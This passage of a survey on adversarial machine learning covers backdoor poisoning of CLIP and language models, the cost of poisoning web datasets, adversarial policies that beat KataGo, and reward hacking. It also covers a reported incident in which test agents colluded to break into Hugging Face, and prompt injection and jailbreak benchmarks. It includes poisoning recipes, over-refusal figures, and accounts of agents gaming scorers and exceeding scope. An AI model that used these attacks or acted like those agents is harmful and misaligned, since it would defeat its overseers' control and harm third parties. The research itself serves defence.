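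To plant a backdoor, the attacker put a checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave each one a caption that mentioned the chosen class. The patch covered less than 1 per cent of each picture. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01 per cent of the data, about half of the attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded. Among earlier attacks on supervised classifiers, those that left the labels looking correct needed to poison about 1 per cent of the data on average.

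Poisoning a contrastive model is harder in one respect than poisoning a supervised one. In supervised learning, the attacker can attach the wrong label directly, but contrastive training can match a poisoned picture to its caption by moving either the picture's embedding, as the attacker wants, or the caption's. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the picture with many different captions, so that moving its embedding was easier than moving all the captions' embeddings.

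A backdoor's effect also depends on the later task. Some backdoored models failed at zero-shot classification but not when Carlini and Terzis trained a simple classifier on their embeddings. To measure the backdoor without relying on a later task, they compared embeddings. Two ordinary pictures typically had a similarity of 0.1, while two pictures with the patch had 0.78, about five standard deviations higher.

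More clean data gave little protection. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked equally well on data sets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only on data sets of 2 million or more. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) but worked consistently on one with 30 million.

The breakdown point helps explain why such a small share of poisoned data is enough. A robust estimate protects what is typical of the whole data set, and the backdoor does not change that. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures. The attacker only needs to determine what the model does with pictures that have the patch. Only the attacker's pictures have it, so they provide all the evidence about it, however many clean pictures the developer adds.

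*CleanCLIP* (2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning can protect multimodal contrastive models, and *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) aims to make this fine-tuning more efficient.

### What it costs to poison the web

An attacker still has to get poisoned data into someone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) introduces two reliable ways to do this.

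Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten data sets they examined. Older data sets tended to be easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

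This attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, which are already in the list. Carlini and Terzis assumed a more powerful attacker, but this one can choose domains whose pictures have useful captions. To plant the basketball backdoor, the attacker could buy sites with basketball pictures and replace those pictures with ones that carry the patch.

The other method exploits data sets built from copies of a website made at fixed times. Wikipedia's official copying process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors usually remove vandalism from the site within minutes, but the edit stays in the copy.

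Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of every picture so that users can detect replacements, and six of the ten data sets adopted hashes. But a hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing, and cannot detect a picture that was already malicious when the maintainers first found it. They also suggested countering attacks that exploit fixed copying times by copying in a random order or adding a delay that gives editors time to remove bad edits.

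### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a large language model's training text to poison it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls such a share, for example 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to write an impractical amount to reach the same share. This gave developers a reason to think that size protected their models.

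Their backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each test with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

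The measure of the attack's success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

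The final results alone do not establish how constant the number of poisoned documents needed to implant the backdoor is across model sizes. They would have looked the same if that number had risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest. But the backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, after they had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

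Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made an existing model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

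The share still matters for other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and its stage of training. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε, theory would generally predict an exponent a of 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. In either case, a smaller share does less damage, so adding clean text should help against general degradation even if it does not stop a backdoor.

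### Whether the poison arrives and survives

Several studies from 2026 address the gaps that Souly and colleagues left. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters:

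0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools. Their estimate uses one public set of filters, and some websites may block automated comments in ways that are not visible in the saved pages. They ruled out advertisements because the extracted text does not include advertising content.

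Graf and colleagues poisoned training text to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, pretrained models selected the attacker's chosen company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and 2.6 points for the largest, with 1.3 billion.

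In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained models to operate a computer by typing commands, and poisoned only the pretraining text. The backdoor makes the model download and run the attacker's program when a file path contains a certain company's name. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, and after three stages of further training on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The model with 600 million parameters did so on 13.1 per cent.

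The poisoned documents that worked best stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system behaves. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of responses more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. This could explain the difference, but it doesn't explain why larger models kept the backdoor better while losing more of the preference for a company.

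The attack was far weaker with little poison. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text gave a success rate of 20 per cent in one run, and 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4 per cent. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Therefore, 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough for a harmful action that has to survive further training.

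Results on whether backdoors survive later training also conflict. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted in the preceding fine-tuning stage, but the same type of training left the backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost unchanged. The two backdoors were planted at different stages and targeted different behaviours, and either difference could explain the conflict.

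*SilentCall* (2026), which studied fine-tuning data for agents that use software tools, supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it found a higher minimum. In 161 runs on one model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 could fail even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, which kept the backdoor hidden.

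### Variety and control over sources

Carlini and Terzis point out that training CLIP on uncurated data makes it robust to new photographs but also lets strangers contribute to its training data. Training only on a small, carefully checked dataset keeps most attackers out but may produce a model that fails on unfamiliar pictures.

The conflict is avoidable in principle. If CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its images, a dataset that was both varied and trustworthy would provide it without the risk. But checking such a dataset would be expensive. Labelling ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars, and web datasets can contain billions of images. Inspecting the trained model instead is unreliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors can be made undetectable.

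Automatic filters make poisoning harder only to the extent that they catch poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and a filter removes 90 per cent of them, the attacker has to get 2,500 into the data before filtering. Hu and colleagues add that rules stated in ordinary prose leave a filter little to detect.

Developers can also exclude the sources that are easiest to poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or filtering them separately. Removing comments would prevent the attack they studied, but comments also contain slang, spelling mistakes and dialect, so a model trained without them might be harder to poison but worse at understanding informal writing.

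## Reinforcement learning with disturbances, opponents and faulty rewards

A developer can filter a web data set before training on it, but a reinforcement learning agent produces much of its data by acting. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) suggests that some learning algorithms may therefore produce policies that resist attack better than others.

When a system acts, one error can also lead to more. Suppose a classifier and a delivery robot each have a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. The classifier makes one error on average, because a wrong label on one picture does not change the next picture. The robot's first wrong turn may take it to streets that its training never covered. If it then fails at every later step, it fails at about 37 of the 100 steps on average. This is the worst case, and a robot that has learned to find its way back will do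 much better. Other agents can make recovery harder, because a rival driver or player can respond to each mistake as it happens.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) for the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Let V(s) be the largest expected discounted reward that an agent can get from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

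V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′, so each action counts for its immediate reward and for the prospects it leads to.

Engineers rarely know P exactly. A robust Markov decision process replaces it with a set 𝒫(s, a) of plausible probability distributions and assumes the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

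Suppose a planner makes a single choice with no later consequences. Action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while action B always gives 8. An ordinary planner picks A, which is worth 9 on average. If the probability could be as low as 0.7, a robust planner picks B, because A is worth only 7 on average in the worst case. Compared with A, B gives 1 less on average if the true probability is 0.9 and 1 more if it is 0.7. The robust planner would switch to A if the lower limit on the probability were above 0.8, so the choice of limit largely determines the decision.

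For longer problems, a program can start from any guess for V, put it into the right side of the equation to get a better one, and repeat. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the guarantee that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size.

The equation assumes that the worst case for one state and action does not limit the worst case for any other. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this property sa-rectangularity and also discuss a weaker version that requires independence only between states. Without an assumption of this kind, solving a robust Markov decision process is strongly NP-hard in general, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov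 Decision Processes* (2023), so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method that always works.

Treating faults on different days as independent can make a planner too cautious. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B on ten successive days, and a fault can lower A's probability to 0.7, and so its expected reward from 9 to 7, on at most two of them. Choosing A every day is then worth at least 8 × 9 + 2 × 7 = 86, compared with 80 for B. A planner that treats the days independently assumes the fault occurs every day, so it values A at 70 and picks B. Grand-Clément covers uncertainty sets that rule out such repeated faults under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

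### Disturbing the agent during training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that exact worst-case methods are practical only in simple environments. For robots, engineers more often add disturbances during training.

In domain randomisation, a simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight and lighting before each practice run. The policy learns to do well on average across these conditions. This protects it against simulator errors and ordinary variation, as long as the real conditions fall within the simulated range. But a policy that does well on average can still fail under a rare combination of conditions. For example, if the simulator draws A's probability uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9, A's average reward is 8, the same as B's, although B's worst-case reward is one point higher.

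An engineer can instead train a second agent to choose the disturbances. Gleave and colleagues cite experiments in which such an adversary pushed a robot or changed the friction. A robot trained this way should cope better with hard pushes, including some that random draws would almost never produce. The protection depends on what the adversary can do. Practice against pushes does not prepare a robot for a false camera image, and small changes to images have fooled policies much as they fool classifiers. The adversary's choices can also include other players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects an environment and an opponent as a pair, since the difficulty of one can depend on the other.

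An attacker might also block an agent's actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play, where an agent learns by playing against itself, and then let an adversary remove some of their actions. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from a factor of 2.2 in a game with 50 states to 4.8 in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. As with the linear spam filter, the effects of random disturbances became a worse guide to the effects of deliberate ones as the problem grew.

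### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues studied an adversary that can only act in the same environment as its victim, and cannot alter the victim's observations, strength or options. They used simulated sports between two robots, including one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many.

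The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its weights, and the victim did not learn during the attack. A fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a way to beat it.

The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

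To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, although it did much worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 per cent of the time.

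The attack worked better against some victims than others. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88 per cent of games against one victim, but against two others it won 62 and 45 per cent, less than normal opponents did. Adversaries did worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its victim, 15 instead of 24, although four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

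Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced this loss. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. However, they had to trip the runner up to win, so the retraining seems to have removed the original weakness but left another.

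### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated athletes were less skilled than people, and a stronger player might have been harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play. It chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

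The first attack took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

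They then trained a new adversary against the patched program for 2,223 GPU-days. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Against the original program, it won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move can take more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

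The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other superhuman programs, but human players have since used ring attacks against several such programs.

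### Attempts to close the hole

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games in positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

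In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new copy. The second replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. The table shows how well ring attacks worked against each program after the attacker had trained against it.

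| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
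| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues had put the first share at 14 per cent, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary the attacker started from. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only about 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 version, which is 0.7 per cent of that version's training compute.

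The May 2024 version had trained on ring positions for almost a year longer than the May 2023 version, yet the attack on it did better. This suggests that more of the same training was not fixing the weakness, though it does not show that the defence was getting weaker, because the networks and attackers also differed. The December 2023 version had another weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 91 per cent of games to an adversary that got it to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing.

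After the arms race, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's compute, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it searched with 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder when the program had time to search. It also appears to have weakened ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66 per cent of games against the defended program with equal search.

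KataGo's developer suspected that it misjudged large rings because its convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so Tseng and colleagues tried a transformer instead. The transformer was also defeated, so convolution alone probably doesn't explain the weakness. But this program had only 563 GPU-days of training and was weaker than KataGo, which makes the result weaker evidence about stronger transformers. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of the two designs that handled ring positions better but remained vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that such a hybrid was also better at recognising "ladders", another pattern that can stretch across the board.

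### Average strength and the best response

A player's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it meets, while its exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock and one who chooses at random both break even on average against opponents who choose all three moves equally often, so their records look the same. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the first player every time and gains nothing on average against the second.

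In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training did not produce such a strategy, even though it made the program superhuman. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

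Studies of other games also find that playing strength does not always predict robustness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a card game that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an attacker trained to beat them, though with only one attack run per defence. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked agents through neutral third parties rather than opponents, including in the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that simple retraining was a poor defence.

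Skill still helps somewhat, since nearly every attack on KataGo did worse when the program searched more. The attackers in the Go studies had a major advantage, because they could play as often as they liked against a copy that never learned from its losses. A program that updates during the attack might resist for longer. But the results undermine the hope that greater skill alone will make a system robust. Go should have been a favourable case, because there are few legal moves and the program already plays against an opponent in every training game.

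### When the learner finds the exploit

The Go adversary is an ordinary learner rewarded for defeating another program. A learner can also search for errors in its own reward. Developers of language models, for example, often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the organisation behind much of the Go research, argues that exploiting the reward model is then part of the training objective, in which case the adversary may simply be gradient descent.

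Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly except for one rare kind, which is worthless but gets the top score. If 0.1 per cent of a language model's answers are of this kind, they hardly affect the reward model's average accuracy. But if a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a worthless one with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also applies here. It gives a probability of 9.5 per cent for 100 answers and 99.3 per cent for 5,000, so rare errors become common as optimisation gets stronger.

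Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, its score on that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. When the program picked the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed

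R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Because the "true" score came from another model, the experiment does not show exactly where people's approval would start to fall.

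Handwritten rewards can be faulty too. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their rewards, includes a task in which an agent must win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against a strong program such as KataGo, presented as another AI agent. The designers expect the agent to rely on its own play, but the task does not explicitly forbid help from a game engine. An agent that used one could win without showing the skill the task is meant to measure.

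### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an AI evaluation organization, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

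Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so looking for one was of little use to them.

This conclusion rests largely on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts the company supplied. They did not cover earlier incidents during training, so their report cannot show how much training had taught the agents to pursue scores in this way.

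### How a learner differs from an outside attacker

A developer can remove a learner's incentive to exploit a faulty reward by correcting the reward, whereas a mail provider cannot remove a spammer's incentive to sell something. The developer can also record every attempt the learner makes and, if the true score can be measured independently, stop training before it falls. People can correct a reward model while training continues, although according to the FAR.AI essay, a policy may find new errors faster than they can fix them.

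The learner and an outside attacker also exploit different errors. Training reinforces only behaviour that raises the reward, so an error that scores good work too low may spoil the training but gives the learner nothing to exploit. An outside attacker may want that kind of error, for instance to get a rival's work rejected. The learner has an advantage over most attackers because it gets a score for every attempt. Gradient descent uses that score, not the developer's intent, so it reinforces an exploit in the same way as legitimate success.

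The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern less well. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was maximising its own score. Correcting the scorer might therefore not have been enough without better isolation. Hugging Face had no control over the agents' tasks or rewards, so it could not have corrected the scorer, and from its side the agents were outside attackers.

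## Language-model agents, which combine the three kinds of learning

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models with access to tools. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent divides a goal into steps by itself and acts much more often than a person checks on it. Developers train such models with all three kinds of learning in turn, so one agent can inherit weaknesses from each.

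### Three stages of training

In self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict text. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests, and poisoned web pages can plant a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning then shows the model examples of good answers, but it may learn habits that work only for requests laid out like the examples. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks, but it may learn to exploit errors in the reward.

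*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well jailbreaks work after each stage of training. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules. The test used 200 harmful requests and four published versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded within 10 queries. Preference training, an extra stage in Tulu 3, uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

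| Version of the model | Attack using gradients | Attack that keeps rewriting the request | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The pretrained model had no safeguards to break. Supervised fine-tuning gave it the best protection, and the later stages undid part of this. A developer who tests only an earlier version may therefore overestimate the safety of the final one, although results from one family of models can't establish that reinforcement learning generally weakens safeguards. Even reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed effects. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98 to 75 per cent but raised that of the gradient attack from 36 to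 67 per cent.

### Errors that nobody intended

Agents also fail when nobody attacks them. Syed and colleagues give examples of an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match "old", and one that gets stuck in a loop and calls another program 10,000 times. An early error can spread to later steps. If a calendar tool returns the wrong date, the agent may book a flight and a hotel for that date.

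People can word or arrange the same request in many ways, and a robust model should handle them equally well. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a change of layout can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. They gave several models maths problems, sometimes preceded by solved examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 solved 93 per cent without examples and slightly more with them. A version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection solved 92 per cent without examples, 2 per cent with one example and 68 per cent with eight. Shilov and colleagues suspect that its security training used too narrow a range of formats, which would mean that the training made the model less robust to harmless changes.

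Agents can also misjudge what they have permission to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asks an assistant to do one thing the user has authorised, such as updating a record, and one the user has not, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

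Stability under small changes in wording also limits some attacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a bound for models that give a verdict, such as a grade, when the attacker can make only small, local edits:

V ≤ 1 − R

where V is the model's vulnerability and R is the expected probability that it keeps its verdict under such edits. The bound does not cover an attacker who can add whole paragraphs, as most people who can email an agent or edit a web page it reads are able to do.

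### Instructions and data in one stream

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, some researchers have hidden requests for a favourable review in their papers, in case the reviewer is a language model.

A more serious attack exploited a coding agent in February 2026. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an account by Cline, which makes a tool for programmers. The attacker posted a report with a specially worded title on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and an agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. Cline's account concerns an unauthorised release of its software on 17 February.

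Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the developer's rules, the user's request and any email or web page the agent reads all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for healthcare agents, therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

Developers put markers between the parts of the input, and well-written software prevents outsiders from forging them. But the model processes these markers as tokens like any others, and it has to learn from training how much they should matter. The network's attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and an order in an email can get as much weight as the user's request.

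The agent also cannot simply refuse to read suspicious material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompt injections with jailbreaks, where the request itself is harmful and refusing it is enough. In a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the agent may need information from the email that contains the attack to carry it out. The agent therefore has to ignore the attacker's sentence while using the rest of the email.

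### Scoring an attack on a language model

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made a difficult field harder. The usual limit on how much an attacker can change an image at least let researchers compare defences and prove robustness within that limit. Attacks on language models have no agreed limit of this kind, because any text might make the model misbehave.

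It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but judging whether a model's answer is harmful may take expertise. Rando and colleagues note that even people have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would be useful. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, but many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge. Maloyan's automated search for such attacks succeeded up to 73.8 per cent of the time against a small judge model, and 19.3 per cent against a committee of seven models. A defence that filters answers with the same judge gets a perfect score, since it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would mark as harmful.

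A model that refuses everything is secure but useless, so evaluators also have to measure how useful a defended model remains. Chen and colleagues suggest that some commercial models refuse too much. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 agent tasks without attacks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0 per cent of the tasks, slightly fewer than a much smaller undefended model, partly because of excessive refusals.

Prompt injections are often easier to score than jailbreaks, because evaluators can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Simple checks can still give wrong results. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer, even inside another word, so "indicate" matches "cat". When Chen and colleagues inspected 1,024 answers, they found 67 false successes of this kind. They removed the errors in that sample by requiring nine verdicts from three judge models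 to agree.

Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow problems with exact definitions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, do this by giving the attacker a harmless goal unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to record specific blood pressure readings. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values. Harmless goals also show whether a model resists the injections themselves or only recognises dangerous actions.

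### Attackers who adapt

Early benchmarks used fixed attacks, which rarely worked on leading models by mid-2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. According to Kurakin and colleagues, this raised attack success against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, the attacker could make up to 800 attempts per task.

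With so many attempts, even an attack that rarely works can be almost certain to succeed at least once. A company might block a sender long before the 800th email, but the attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the best ones unchanged on other models. These emails succeeded in 63.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

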